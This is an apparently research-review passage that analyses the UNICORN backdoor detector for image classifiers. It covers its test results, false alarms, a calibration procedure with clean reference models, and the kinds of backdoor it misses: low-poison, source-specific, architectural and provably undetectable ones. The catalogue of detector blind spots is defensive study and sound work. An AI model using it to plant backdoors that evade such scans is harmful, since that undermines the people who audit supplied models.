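Some of the disagreement arises because the tests measure different things. For quantization on ResNet18, UNICORN's ASR-Inv was 99.33%, it flagged 85% of models in the BAN tests, and it identified the target in 34% of the BTI-DBF trials. These results are compatible. Suppose the real target is airplane, and the search finds one trigger that sends 99% of images to airplane and another that sends 99% to ship. The scan correctly flags the model, but both triggers have the same ASR-Inv, so it cannot show which label the attacker chose.

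Detection also seems to depend on how much data the attacker poisons, which gives an attacker who wants to avoid detection good reason to poison less. Wang and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data in their patch attacks, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10. In the CSO tests, the patch attack poisoned only 0.1%, or 50 images, and the real trigger still worked 99.92% of the time. UNICORN's detection rate there was 54%, compared with 95% in the original test. The results on traffic signs fit the same explanation. UNICORN detected 12% of patch backdoors when 0.1% of the data was poisoned and 98% when 3.2% was, although the second attack applied to only seven source classes.

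The 90% threshold can also be too high to detect a weak attack. In the CSO tests on CIFAR-10, the real warps succeeded only 84.46% of the time on average. If UNICORN had recovered such a warp exactly, the ASR-Inv would have been too low to raise an alarm.

The clean models evidently differ between the tests as well. Neural Cleanse flagged 5% of clean ResNet18 models in Wang and colleagues' test, none in the BAN tests and 28% in the CSO tests. Part of UNICORN's high false alarm rate in the CSO tests may therefore be due to those particular models. The teams trained their models differently, with the BAN team using 200 epochs of stochastic gradient descent, for example, and the CSO team using 100 epochs of Adam.

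The search settings are harder to compare across tests. Each team said it used the defaults, but UNICORN flagged 5% of clean models in one test, 48% in another and all of them in the BAN team's first attempt. The program's defaults may differ from the paper's, and the searches used between 100 and 2,500 images.

Chance could explain some of the gap. The interval for BAN's 6 in 20 runs from 12% to 54%, which overlaps with the interval for 1 in 20. If the true rates were equal, a gap this large would occur about 9% of the time. The 50 trials in the other two tests also provide less information than 50 independent trials would, because five runs on the same model are likely to give similar results. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) uses a larger benchmark, with 210 clean models and 1,200 backdoored ones across four datasets and 12 architectures, but does not test UNICORN.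 With 210 clean models, the interval around a measured rate of 5% would be about 2% to 9%.

Researchers usually spend more effort tuning their own method than its rivals, and every test of UNICORN was run by its designers or a competitor. Results can differ widely between teams, as they did for BTI-DBF. In its own team's trials on CIFAR-10, BTI-DBF named the target 98% to 100% of the time. When the BAN team ran the original version, it caught 25% of patch backdoors and flagged no clean models. The CSO paper reports that BTI-DBF flagged every clean model until the researchers added a threshold.

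### Why clean models raise alarms

A clean classifier can have weaknesses that work much like a backdoor. A well-known example is the universal adversarial perturbation, a single faint pattern that makes a model misclassify most images. UNICORN's networks can adapt the change to each image, so they have many more ways to fool a clean model.

The search may also recover features that normally identify a class. In *Universal Soldier* (2023), researchers ran trigger inversion on a small digit classifier with no limit on mask size. For the backdoored class, the search recovered features of the trigger. For each clean class, it tended to recover features unique to that class, because nothing else would make the model recognize it. The researchers warn that with traffic signs or larger datasets, some class features may be so strong that a change about as small as a trigger is enough to make the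 model predict that class.

The CSO experiments partly support this explanation. When the researchers discouraged a detector called MMBD from using the suspected class's normal features, its false alarms fell from 14% to 4% of trials on CIFAR-10 and from 24% to 14% on GTSRB. The same change to Neural Cleanse lowered its false alarms from 38% to 26% on GTSRB but raised them slightly on CIFAR-10, from 28% to 30%. The researchers did not try the change with UNICORN.

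The most extensive evidence comes from Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. Two of UNICORN's designers, Zhenting Wang and Shiqing Ma, worked on the study. It defines a natural backdoor as a weakness in a normally trained model that someone can exploit by applying one fixed transformation to any input. The team found 315 natural backdoors in 56 models downloaded from the internet, including language models. Neural Cleanse found only 24, all patches. Searching for more kinds of trigger therefore uncovers many more natural backdoors in models that nobody is known to have attacked.

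One experiment used the same formula as UNICORN but fixed φ as the Fourier transform, which describes an image by its frequencies. It found triggers in 20 normally trained models. On average, these triggers sent 89.40% of all inputs to one chosen label, just short of UNICORN's threshold, even though the search could not learn φ.

They also looked for natural versions of known attacks in 20 CIFAR-10 models. For each model, they tried five or six target labels and accepted only triggers no larger than those attackers plant. The table gives the success rate of the best trigger found for each model.

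| Kind of trigger | Average | Range | Models above 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 88.31% | 75.89–95.54% | 11 of 20 |
| Blended overlay | 86.39% | 61.34–99.91% | 13 of 20 |
| Sinusoidal pattern | 68.65% | 39.32–86.31% | 0 of 20 |
| Colour filter | 67.99% | 29.51–94.41% | 1 of 20 |
| Warp | 31.50% | 18.90–46.38% | 0 of 20 |
| Input-aware pattern | 57.73% | 37.46–82.08% | 0 of 20 |
| Faint noise that encodes a message | 95.53% | 73.45–99.60% | 19 of 20 |
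| Sunrise style | 89.78% | 74.12–98.08% | 11 of 20 |

All 20 models had at least one trigger above 90%. A search able to find all these kinds of trigger would flag every model under the 90% rule, unless its constraints excluded them. On the clean ResNet18, the natural patch reached 94.99%, slightly more than the 92.40% that Neural Cleanse achieved on Wang and colleagues' backdoored ResNet18. So an ASR-Inv in that range is weak evidence of tampering when the recovered trigger is a patch.

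A warp would be stronger evidence of a backdoor, since no natural warp worked on even half the images. Tao and colleagues attribute this to the attack's very specific distortions, which do not occur in real pictures. But their search approximated warps with a small network and limited the change in pixel values, so a less restricted search might find more. UNICORN's recovered trigger also may not look like the planted one, so judging by appearance alone is risky.

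UNICORN's disentanglement constraint should exclude some natural triggers, because it requires a trigger to work alongside another picture's features. Tao and colleagues tested STRIP, a defence that makes a similar check by overlaying clean pictures on a suspicious input and seeing whether the model keeps giving the same answer. Planted triggers usually still work under the overlay, which exposes them. STRIP reliably caught natural patch triggers in only 3 of 20 ImageNet models, apparently because these triggers rely on ordinary features that get mixed up with those of the overlaid picture. However, UNICORN's search can keep strengthening a natural trigger until it satisfies the constraint.

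Natural backdoors usually seem to come from the training data. Tao and colleagues used 100 images to build triggers that worked on three clean models at once, then applied them to five other models trained on the same dataset. Most of the triggers worked on more than 70% of images, though one that altered image features worked on only about half of the images for three of the models. Reese and colleagues hypothesize that detectors raise more false alarms on models with more natural weaknesses.

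An alarm caused by a natural trigger is false if the defender wants to know whether a supplier tampered with the model, but correct if the defender wants to know whether somebody could exploit it. Tao and colleagues found a natural patch that covered 0.9% of the image and made an ImageNet classifier assign the target label to 93.82% of the validation images. A typical planted patch in their comparison covered 4.6%.

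### What an alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm is correct also depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a defender scans 1,000 models, of which 50 (5%) are infected. The table applies the measured rates, averaged over the attacks in each test, to these models.

| Source of the rates | Infected models flagged | Clean models flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, ResNet18 | 47.5 of 50 | 47.5 of 950 | 50% |
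| BAN tests, ResNet18 | 42.5 of 50 | 285 of 950 | 13% |
| BAN tests, DenseNet121 | 37 of 50 | 380 of 950 | 9% |

Even at the original rates, an alarm would be right no more than half the time, because clean models outnumber infected ones by 19 to 1. This figure is uncertain because the sample is small. About 97% of alarms would be right if the false alarm rate were at the bottom of the interval for 1 in 20, but only 17% would be right if it were at the top.

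The rates in the CSO tests are even worse. Averaged over eight attacks on CIFAR-10, UNICORN raised an alarm and named the right target in 53% of trials, and it flagged clean models 48% of the time. At those rates, about 5% of alarms would identify a real target.

If fewer than 5% of models have backdoors, a smaller share of alarms will be correct. Scans of public repositories have found no coordinated attack, so the share of backdoored models there could be far below 5%. If it were one in 1,000, fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct at Wang and colleagues' detection and false-alarm rates.

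A scan that raises no alarm is more informative. In the example where 5% of models are infected, it lowers the chance of a backdoor to 0.3% at Wang and colleagues' rates and to 1.1% at BAN's ResNet18 rates. These figures apply only to attacks like those in the tests.

Defenders could scan each flagged model again and act only on a second alarm. If the errors in the two scans were independent, BAN's false alarm rate on ResNet18 would fall from 30% to 9%, and its detection rate from 85% to 72%. About 30% of the models flagged twice would have a backdoor, compared with 13% of those flagged by a single scan. But a second scan wouldn't help if the false alarm comes from a natural trigger that the search finds every time.

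### False alarms with many labels

Under the 90% rule, one passing label is enough to flag a model, so each additional label adds another chance of a false alarm. If each label of a clean model independently has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of n labels passes is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Labels | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10% |
| 43 | 35% |
| 200 | 87% |

To keep the false alarm rate for the whole model at 5%, the rate per label would have to be about 0.5% with ten labels and 0.026% with 200. Wang and colleagues reported ASR-Inv for models with 200 labels, but their detection test used only ten.

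False alarms for different labels in the same model are probably not independent. A search with enough freedom to reach one label may well reach others, which would concentrate false alarms in fewer models. The CSO tests suggest this. UNICORN's false alarm rate was 48% on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels. If labels were independent and the per-label rate stayed the same, the rate on GTSRB, which has 43 labels, would be 94%, but it was 54%. This is only a rough check because the datasets and architectures also differ. A defender needs to measure the rate for the task at hand.

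### Calibrating with clean reference models

A defender can replace the 90% threshold with a comparison against models known to be clean. Nobody has published a test of the following procedure with UNICORN.

1. Collect clean reference models with the same architecture, task and approximate accuracy as the suspect. Training them takes far more than ten images per class, so the defender needs a trusted dataset for the task.
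2. Choose the search settings using one group of reference models, then set that group aside. If the defender measures false alarms on the same models used to choose the settings, the measured rate will be too low.
3. With the settings fixed, scan every label of each model in a second group. Measure ASR-Inv on held-out images from the other classes.
4. Record the highest ASR-Inv for each reference model. This accounts for the number of labels, because every model has the same number of chances to score highly.
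5. Plant known backdoors in a few more models, including some with very little poisoned data, and check that the search gives them higher scores than the clean ones.
6. Scan the suspect with the same settings and number of runs, and see where its highest ASR-Inv ranks among those of the clean models.

Suppose the highest scores of 19 clean reference models range from 58% to 93%, with two above 90%. The original rule would flag both of those models. If the suspect scores 97%, it ranks first of 20, which a clean suspect that resembled the references would do only 5% of the time. If it scores 92% and ranks third, the evidence is much weaker, because such a clean suspect would rank third or higher 15% of the time.

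At 20 minutes per scan, scanning 19 references with ten labels takes about six hours on one graphics card, not counting training time. Lowering the false alarm rate to 1% in this way requires 99 references and about 33 hours. With 200 labels and small images, even 19 references take more than five days. A defender who prefers a fixed threshold needs to scan 59 clean models without a single alarm to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 5%, and 299 to show that it is below 1%.

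The defender can also use the references to see which labels are naturally easy to reach. If the suspect's highest score is 92% for frog, and frog averages 88% in the references, the dataset probably explains the score. A score of 85% for truck would be more suspicious if truck averages 40%, even though 85% is below the original threshold. To use this in the ranking, the defender can subtract each label's reference average before taking the highest score. The defender must score each reference against the average of the others, since including its own score would make it look more normal than it is.

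After an alarm, the defender can apply the recovered trigger to the reference models. If it also works on them, the cause is probably a natural weakness that they share with the suspect. If it works only on the suspect, a planted backdoor becomes more likely, but this is weaker evidence because a search on one model can find adversarial changes specific to that model. Tao and colleagues built their triggers on three models at once to avoid such changes. The defender can check for this problem by searching for triggers on each clean reference model and testing how often they work on the others. If they rarely do, the suspect's trigger failing to transfer is little evidence of a backdoor.

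## Triggers the search misses and why

A scan that finds nothing is reassuring only if the search could have found the backdoor. UNICORN looks for a single faint change that makes the model give pictures of every class the same label by acting on a small share of the model's features. It can miss backdoors that work differently, even with good settings and plenty of computing time.

### Triggers that differ from image to image

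Each UNICORN search uses one mask and one pattern for all images. A sample-specific trigger has a different pixel pattern for each image, so the variation has to come from the networks P and Q, which a defender typically trains on about 100 images. The input-aware attack (IAD) is the best-tested example. ISSBA, another example, hides a short message in each image as faint noise.

In the BTI-DBF tests, UNICORN identified IAD's target label in 9 of 50 trials (18%), while guessing among ten labels would be right 10% of the time. If the trials were independent, guessing would do at least as well as UNICORN about 6% of the time. In Xu and colleagues' plot of the model's features, images with the triggers UNICORN recovered lay well apart from images with the real triggers.

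The formula is probably not the main cause of these misses. Taken literally, it covers every possible trigger, and UNICORN handles warps, which, like IAD triggers, change the pixels differently in each image. But warps are easier because they apply one displacement map to all images, while IAD computes each pattern with a neural network.

An experiment with BTI-DBF, which creates triggered images with a single U-Net and no shared mask or pattern, gives better evidence. The method identified IAD's target in every trial, but in only 22% of trials when Xu and colleagues removed the step that separates ordinary features from suspicious ones. A shared pattern cannot explain that low rate.

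UNICORN scored low in these tests even though every method had 2,500 images, so a shortage of images doesn't explain its score either. A defender with only 100 images might do even worse.

That leaves the optimization, which could fail in two ways. Gradient descent might never reach the real trigger, even though that trigger would give a lower loss. Or other changes might give an equally low loss, so the loss would not favor the real one. The BTI-DBF experiment suggests the second, because a different objective solved the problem with the same U-Net and images. The four other older searches in the tests also scored between 16% and 24% on IAD, although some looked for pixel patterns and one for features.

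A researcher could test this by training P and Q to reproduce IAD's real trigger on a model with a known backdoor, then continuing the normal search from there. If the loss started well below the values that ordinary searches reach, gradient descent was failing to find the trigger; otherwise, the problem would be the loss function. Xu and colleagues do not report such a test.

In the BAN tests, UNICORN flagged 44 of 60 models with IAD across the three architectures. This better-looking count includes models flagged for the wrong label, and UNICORN also flagged many clean models.

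Neither set of tests includes ISSBA. Even recovering a trigger would be weak evidence of tampering, since Tao and colleagues found similar natural triggers in almost all the normally trained models they searched.

### Backdoors that work on only some classes

A source-specific backdoor responds to its trigger only on images of certain classes. For example, the trigger might make the model label trucks as birds but have no effect on other images. In an all-to-all attack, each class has its own target, such as the next label in the list. UNICORN's search requires a single change that makes the model give all the clean images the same label, and Wang and colleagues tested it only on attacks with a single target.

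Suppose a model has ten equally common classes and a backdoor that makes it classify trucks, but no other class, as birds. Even if the search recovered the trigger exactly, the ASR-Inv for the bird label would be about 11%, because the trigger works on only one of the nine other classes. An all-to-all backdoor would give about 11% for every label. Both are far below the 90% threshold.

The loss function also steers the search away from such a trigger. Suppose the real trigger gives the bird label a probability of 0.99 on trucks and 0.01 on the other eight classes. The average cross-entropy is then 4.09. An ordinary adversarial change that gives the bird label a probability of 0.5 on every image has a cross-entropy of only 0.69, so gradient descent favours it.

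The disentanglement constraint makes this worse because it requires the trigger's features to produce the target label when combined with any other picture's features. This backdoor activates only when a picture contains both the trigger and a truck. If the search combines the features of a triggered truck with those of a clean frog, much of the evidence for a truck is lost, and the backdoor may not activate.

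In slides about BAN, Xu and colleagues say that optimizing for one class at a time limits UNICORN and similar methods against all-to-all attacks. They did not run UNICORN on such attacks, but they used FeatureRE to repair models. The repair cut the attack success rate of a single-target warp from 99.37% to 0.03%, but left the rate of an all-to-all warp almost unchanged, at 91.86% before and 91.96% after. They had to give FeatureRE one target label, so it could address at most a tenth of the all-to-all backdoor.

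The search still sometimes finds backdoors with few source classes. In the CSO tests on traffic signs, UNICORN detected 98% of patch backdoors that had only seven source classes out of 43. If those triggers had worked only on those seven classes, ASR-Inv could not have exceeded about 17%. Perhaps the models also responded to the patch on other classes, or the search found a stronger version of the patch that worked on more classes.

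### What it costs to test every pair

A defender can look for source-specific and all-to-all backdoors by running a separate search for every pair of source and target labels, which takes n(n − 1) searches for n labels. The table uses assumed values of 120 seconds per search on small images and a 1% chance of a false alarm per search on a clean model.

| Labels | Searches | Time on one graphics card | Expected false alarms in a clean model |
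|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 3 hours | 0.9 |
| 43 | 1,806 | 2.5 days | 18 |
| 200 | 39,800 | 55 days | 398 |
| 1,000 | 999,000 | 3.8 years | 9,990 |

Larger images would take much longer. FeatureRE took roughly two hours per label on ImageNet. If each pair took that long, 39,800 searches would take about nine years on one machine.

The times are correct only if a search for one pair needs as many updates as a search over all classes. A program that ran a fixed number of epochs would finish sooner, because each epoch would cover only the images of one source class, but it would train the U-Nets with far fewer updates.

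Having few clean images is a problem too. A defender with ten clean images per class has ten images for each pair. Setting aside two of them to measure ASR-Inv leaves eight for training two U-Nets. With two test images, the measured rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

The false alarm rate per search would probably exceed 1%, because turning one class into a similar one is easier than turning every class into the same target. The 200 ImageNet classes in the BAN experiments include 19 kinds of terrier, which make 342 ordered pairs. A faint change to the fur might make a clean model classify a Yorkshire terrier as an Australian terrier. The defender would need to compare each pair with the same pair in clean reference models, which multiplies the computation again.

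The disentanglement constraint also needs to change. In a search for one pair, both images in each combination should come from the source class. Otherwise, the constraint would still require the trigger to work alongside the features of other classes.

### Large and visible changes

UNICORN's limits on SSIM and mask size can exclude the real trigger when the attacker does not need to make it faint, for example when the trigger is an ordinary object such as a hat.

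Whether an object passes the SSIM limit depends on the size of the image as well as the size of the object. Suppose a pair of glasses covers 120 × 40 pixels of a face photograph 224 pixels wide. With an 11 × 11 window centred on every pixel, about 13% of the windows overlap the glasses. If those windows scored 0 and the rest scored 1, the average would be 0.87, just above the limit of 0.85. If the photograph were shrunk to 32 pixels wide, the glasses would cover about 17 × 6 pixels and overlap 42% of the windows, and the average would be 0.58. The true scores would usually be higher, but the same glasses could pass in a model that takes large images and fail in one that takes small images.

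Strong filters can break the SSIM limit too. If a filter multiplies the contrast by a and leaves the average brightness of every window unchanged, the score is approximately

2a/(1 + a²).

A filter with a = 1.2 scores 0.98, but the score falls to 0.85 at about a = 1.8 and to 0.80 at a = 2. Real filters also change the brightness, which lowers the score further. Inverting the colours reverses the pattern of light and dark, so the score becomes negative. A left-right flip also scores poorly on most pictures, so the limit would probably exclude it even if the networks could represent it.

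The effect of the mask limit is harder to predict because it depends on the representation that P learns. In the earlier greyscale example, the trigger overwrites two of the three numbers for each pixel, or 67% of the representation, far above the 10% limit. To meet the limit, P would have to learn a representation in which the trigger changes a smaller share of the numbers. This is evidently possible for some filters, since UNICORN recovered working triggers for all three Instagram filters.

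A search that excludes the real trigger can still detect the backdoor. Wang and colleagues point out that a change similar to the planted trigger can also activate the backdoor, and they found that models learn pixel triggers more precisely than other kinds. A weaker version of a strong filter might therefore work well enough for the search to flag the model. This is less likely with physical objects, because part of an object, such as half a hat, may not activate the backdoor. Wang and colleagues did not test UNICORN on physical objects.

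Tests of other searches show that a limit on size can make them miss large triggers. *Isolate Trigger* used a pattern of stripes covering the entire image. Neural Cleanse, which penalizes large masks, identified only 11% of the backdoored classes in the handwritten-digit model and 10% in the traffic-sign model. UNICORN recovers stripes well in its own experiments, so a learned representation can overcome some of the problem, provided that the transformed image still passes the SSIM limit.

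### Backdoors that resemble ordinary features

The disentanglement constraint assumes that about 10% of the model's features carry enough of the trigger's effect to force the target label. This assumption fails if the backdoor spreads its effect across many features or uses features that also represent ordinary image content.

Suppose a model has ten features and predicts the target label when their combined evidence for it exceeds 6 (the numbers are invented). One trigger adds 10 to a single feature. A feature mask that covers this feature transfers all 10 when the image's features are combined with another picture's, so the trigger satisfies the constraint. Another trigger adds 1 to each of the ten features. It works just as well on a real image, but a mask that covers one feature transfers only 1, which is too little for the model to predict the target label, so the trigger fails the constraint.

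The BAN team tested several searches on two attacks designed to make triggered images resemble clean ones inside the model. Adap-Blend uses a faint overlay, and SSDT combines a source-specific backdoor with triggers that vary between images. In the SSDT models, the trigger was meant to affect only images of class 1, making the model classify them as class 0. The table gives the number of ResNet18 models each method flagged, out of 20 per column. BTI-DBF* is the team's corrected version of BTI-DBF, with a penalty on the size of the feature mask.

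| Method | Adap-Blend | SSDT | Clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TABOR | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 17 | 0 | 2 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| BTI-DBF* | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| BAN | 20 | 20 | 0 |

(The paper's results call the first attack Adap-Patch, but its text and settings describe Adap-Blend.)

Xu and colleagues write that BAN resists both attacks while other methods fail. Their results support this only for SSDT, where BTI-DBF* did as well as BAN. UNICORN flagged all 20 Adap-Blend models. Its false alarms on clean models make this less impressive, but 20 is still well above 6 out of 20. An attack can make triggered and clean images harder to tell apart in the model's features overall and still leave a few features that force the target label.

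The planted trigger's strength may matter more when the threshold is fixed. In the BTI-DBF experiments, a similar overlay attack succeeded 81.46% of the time, which is already below UNICORN's threshold.

Xu and colleagues attribute the missed SSDT triggers to features that closely resemble ordinary ones. This doesn't easily explain why BTI-DBF*, which also works by separating ordinary features from suspicious ones, flagged all 20 models. The four methods that failed all search for one label at a time and require the trigger to work on every class, while the two that succeeded do neither. The source-specific design therefore seems at least as likely a cause as the overlap in features. Separate tests of a source-specific patch and a single-target trigger whose features overlap with ordinary ones would show how much each property contributes.

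UNICORN also scores strangely low on SSDT. It flagged 6 of 20 clean models, so it should have raised some false alarms on the SSDT models even if it missed every real trigger. If the alarm rates on clean and SSDT models were equal, a gap this large would occur about 2% of the time. The paper does not explain the gap. The SSDT models may have had fewer natural weaknesses, or the team may have used different settings or counted only alarms for the true target.

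FeatureRE provides clearer evidence that overlap between triggered and clean features can hurt a search. Its accuracy fell sharply on models trained to keep those features from separating. Nobody has published the same experiment with UNICORN.

### Simple patches with weak features

Searches that use the model's features can do worse than Neural Cleanse on the simplest triggers. Across the three architectures in the BAN tests, Neural Cleanse flagged 56 of the 60 models backdoored with a patch trigger, while UNICORN, which uses features, flagged 49. For blended noise triggers, the counts were 59 and 55. UNICORN missed more of these backdoors even though it raised far more false alarms.

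Xu and colleagues suggest that simple triggers leave weaker traces in the features. To measure this, they trained a mask to keep the features the model needs to classify clean images correctly, with a penalty on the mask's size. They then gave the model's last layer either the kept features or the rest, and computed the cross-entropy for the correct label. A high loss on the rest is meant to show that strong backdoor features are pulling the model towards another label.

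| Trigger | Size of mask, as a share of all features | Loss on kept features | Loss on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 28% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Blended noise | 25% | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Warp | 90% | 0.06 | 2.34 |
| Input-aware pattern | 96% | 0.03 | 2.25 |
| Quantization | 87% | 0.09 | 2.80 |

For the patch, a loss of 0.26 corresponds to a typical probability of 77% for the correct label. The supposedly suspicious features still classify clean images well, so the mask has not isolated the backdoor. Xu and colleagues argue that the extra penalties in recent searches bias them towards strong features and cause them to miss weak ones like these.

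The evidence for strong features in the other attacks is less clear than it looks. The losses for the warp and the input-aware pattern are close to 2.30, the value for a uniform guess. The mask left only 10% of the features for the warp and 4% for the input-aware pattern, and those remaining features may have contained too little information to classify anything. Only quantization's loss of 2.80 is clearly worse than a uniform guess.

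The measurement is also sensitive to the penalty on mask size. In one CIFAR-10 example, the mask shrank from 96% of the features to 7% when Xu and colleagues raised the penalty from 0.7 to 0.8. They used 0.75 in the main tests, so a small difference between two models could give one a large mask and the other a small one.

A separate experiment supports the general idea more strongly. Xu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned training data in patch attacks and measured the loss on the remaining features. The loss rose from 0.17 with 1% poisoned data to 2.43 with 20% and 4.27 with 50%. Values above 2.30 mean the features mislead the model. Patch attacks with less poisoned data thus appear to leave weaker features, which fits UNICORN's lower detection rate for them in the CSO tests.

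The 1% mask limit that the BAN team appears to have used could be a simpler explanation for UNICORN's misses on patches. In Wang and colleagues' own detection test, UNICORN did as well as Neural Cleanse on patches. Running both searches on the BAN models with a 10% mask limit would show whether weak features or the 1% limit caused the difference.

### Recovering a class instead of the trigger

A search can find a pattern that produces the target label but isn't the attacker's trigger. *Isolate Trigger* describes this problem in a model that recognizes the faces of 83 celebrities. In its main example, a trigger makes the model identify Leonardo DiCaprio as Hugh Jackman, but Neural Cleanse tends to reconstruct parts of Jackman's face instead of the trigger. The paper calls these parts "source features", its term for the natural features of any class. Here they belong to the target class, Jackman,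 while the images the attacker wants to mislabel are of DiCaprio.

The researchers attribute these misses to training time. A model usually spends many epochs learning to recognize faces and far fewer learning the backdoor. They argue that it therefore responds more readily to facial features, so gradient descent finds those first. The problem is worse when the trigger overlaps the face or is itself a natural feature, such as the smile used in one of their attacks.

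The search can be wrong even when the trigger it recovers has a high success rate. For a trigger that overlapped the face, the patterns recovered by Neural Cleanse and Isolate Trigger each caused errors on 99% of images, but the average pixel difference from the real trigger was 0.153 for Neural Cleanse and 0.071 for Isolate Trigger. For the smile, Neural Cleanse's pattern also caused errors on 99% of images, yet the method identified only 72% of the backdoored classes.

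The researchers compared their method with Neural Cleanse and two other searches, but not with UNICORN. UNICORN's SSIM limit should prevent it from drawing a new face over the old one. A faint change that activates Jackman's features could still stay within that limit, and it could satisfy the disentanglement constraint because those features do produce Jackman's label. Testing the recovered trigger on clean reference models can expose this mistake.

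### Limits that the TrojAI programme found

In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the final report on the IARPA programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues found trigger inversion especially successful on the larger models in the later rounds, where weight analysis became less effective. But they warn that natural weaknesses make it hard to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. A trigger hidden among such weaknesses is hard to recognize even when the search finds it.

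They also report that detection methods transfer poorly between kinds of data. Techniques that work on images often fail on text, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt theirs. UNICORN can adjust a pixel by a tiny amount and measure the effect, but a sentence is made of separate words with no gradual steps between them. Wang and colleagues leave language models to future work and note that triggers in these models can be words, tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) or changes to the numbers that represent them.

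Triggers in large language models can be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. According to Reese and colleagues, such triggers and the enormous number of possible inputs make traditional detection methods computationally infeasible.

### Backdoors in the network's structure

UNICORN also assumes that part of a trigger slightly raises the probability of the target label, so gradient descent can improve the trigger step by step. This may not hold for an architectural backdoor, which consists of extra operations in the network itself. These operations can output exactly zero until the complete trigger appears. Small changes to an ordinary image then leave that output at zero, so its gradient is also zero and can't guide the search toward the trigger.

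In *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), Childress, Collyer and Knapp conclude that trigger inversion rarely addresses backdoors built into a model's architecture. Some respond only when several partial triggers appear together. Others are introduced when a compiler converts the model to run on a particular device, so a defender who scans the original model would be searching a different network from the one in use.

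Reading a model's design can't reliably replace a search. In one user study that the survey cites, only 37% of professional reviewers noticed an inserted branch. Automated scanners also look for suspicious structures, and one has flagged models in a public repository. Childress and colleagues treat those cases as suspicious but unconfirmed, because no public analysis has shown that a trigger can activate the hidden branches.

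If the supplier claims to use a standard architecture, the defender can load the weights into a trusted copy of it, which would lack any extra branches, and run UNICORN on that copy to look for backdoors in the weights. This does not protect against a compromised compiler, which could add a branch later.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better searches cannot solve every case. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved two results about undetectable backdoors. The results differ in the defender's access to the model, but both assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

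One result applies to any classifier but assumes the defender can only submit inputs and see the outputs. The backdoor responds to inputs that contain a valid digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Even a defender who can query both the original model and the backdoored one has no efficient way to find an input on which they differ.

This result does not cover UNICORN, because UNICORN uses the model's weights. A defender who inspects the weights might find the part of the network that checks signatures and become suspicious of the model. But the weights would not help the search recover a working trigger, because digital signatures remain secure even when everyone can see how to check them.

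In the other result, the defender has the complete network and its training data, which is more than a UNICORN user has. Even so, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. A search such as UNICORN could still find changes that make the backdoored model misclassify images, but it would find them equally often in clean models, so no threshold on ASR-Inv could separate the two.

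This stronger result applies only to certain simple models, which pass the input through a layer of random features or random weights. Childress and colleagues summarize the work more broadly, saying that even full access to a model may not allow reliable detection. The proof does not cover fully trained image classifiers such as ResNet18, so it does not show that UNICORN must fail on them. It does rule out a search that detects every backdoor in every kind of network, unless the underlying mathematical problems turn out to be easy.

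## Other searches and when to use them

UNICORN trains two networks that can learn almost any change to an image, and uses penalties to rule out the wrong ones. A defender can instead fix the form of the trigger, use a frozen network to limit the possible changes, or avoid searching label by label. These choices can make a scan faster or reduce false alarms, but each makes some kind of trigger harder to find.

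### Fixing the form of the trigger

In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) set one of the model's neurons at a time to different levels and observe the output. A neuron is suspect if it raises the same label's score whatever the image shows, and they then search for a trigger that activates it. With only one image per label, they detected over 90% of backdoored models in most of their tests.

For filter triggers, ABS replaces the mask and pattern with a linear layer and searches for its coefficients, so each new colour is a weighted sum of old colours. Greyscale conversion fits this form exactly, but a gamma curve does not, because no weighted sum can brighten the middle tones while leaving black and white unchanged.

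*BEAGLE* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) tested the filter search on groups of 20 backdoored and 20 clean models, where guessing would be right half the time. The search classified 90% of the models correctly when the trigger was the Nashville filter, which changes the values in one colour channel, but only 60% when it was the Toaster filter. Toaster turns the centre of the picture dark orange and lightens the surroundings, and a single set of coefficients for the whole image cannot do both.

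*DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) defines a separate template for each family of triggers. The patch template has a location, a size, a shape and a pattern. The warp template follows the WaNet attack, which stretches a small grid of random shifts over the image. The search therefore only has to find 18 to 72 numbers, depending on the grid, whereas UNICORN has to train two U-Nets for the same trigger.

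DeBackdoor needs only the model's outputs, so it also works on a model that the supplier offers through an online service. Without gradients, it has to try triggers and keep the better ones. The attack success rate is a poor guide for this, because a small improvement in the trigger usually changes no labels. Popovic and colleagues therefore use a smoothed version, the average over the clean images of

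1/(1 + e^(−λd)),

where d is the target label's score minus the highest score of any other label. Suppose λ is 10 and a change to the trigger raises d from −0.3 to −0.1 on some image. The model still gives the wrong label, so the ordinary success rate stays the same, but the image's smoothed score rises from 0.05 to 0.27.

The search uses simulated annealing. It starts with a random trigger and changes it slightly at each step, for example by moving the patch or recolouring one pixel. It keeps every improvement, and early on it also keeps many changes that make the trigger worse, which helps it avoid getting stuck. Popovic and colleagues use 32 images and 10,000 steps, or 1,000 steps for warps and faint noise.

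Together, the templates for patches, overlays, warps and faint noise take about 145 seconds per label on CIFAR-10, or 24 minutes for ten labels on one V100 card, which is close to UNICORN's time. But running one template for 10,000 steps on 32 images requires at least 320,000 queries per label, which could be slow or expensive through an online service.

Triggers recovered with the warp template had an average smoothed score of 99.9% on CIFAR-10 models with a single-target warp and 28.8% on clean models. Popovic and colleagues compared DeBackdoor with six other detectors and report a false alarm rate of at most 4%, although they took most of the other detectors' figures from an earlier paper. DeBackdoor's lowest detection rate in that comparison was 74%, for source-specific filters on traffic signs.

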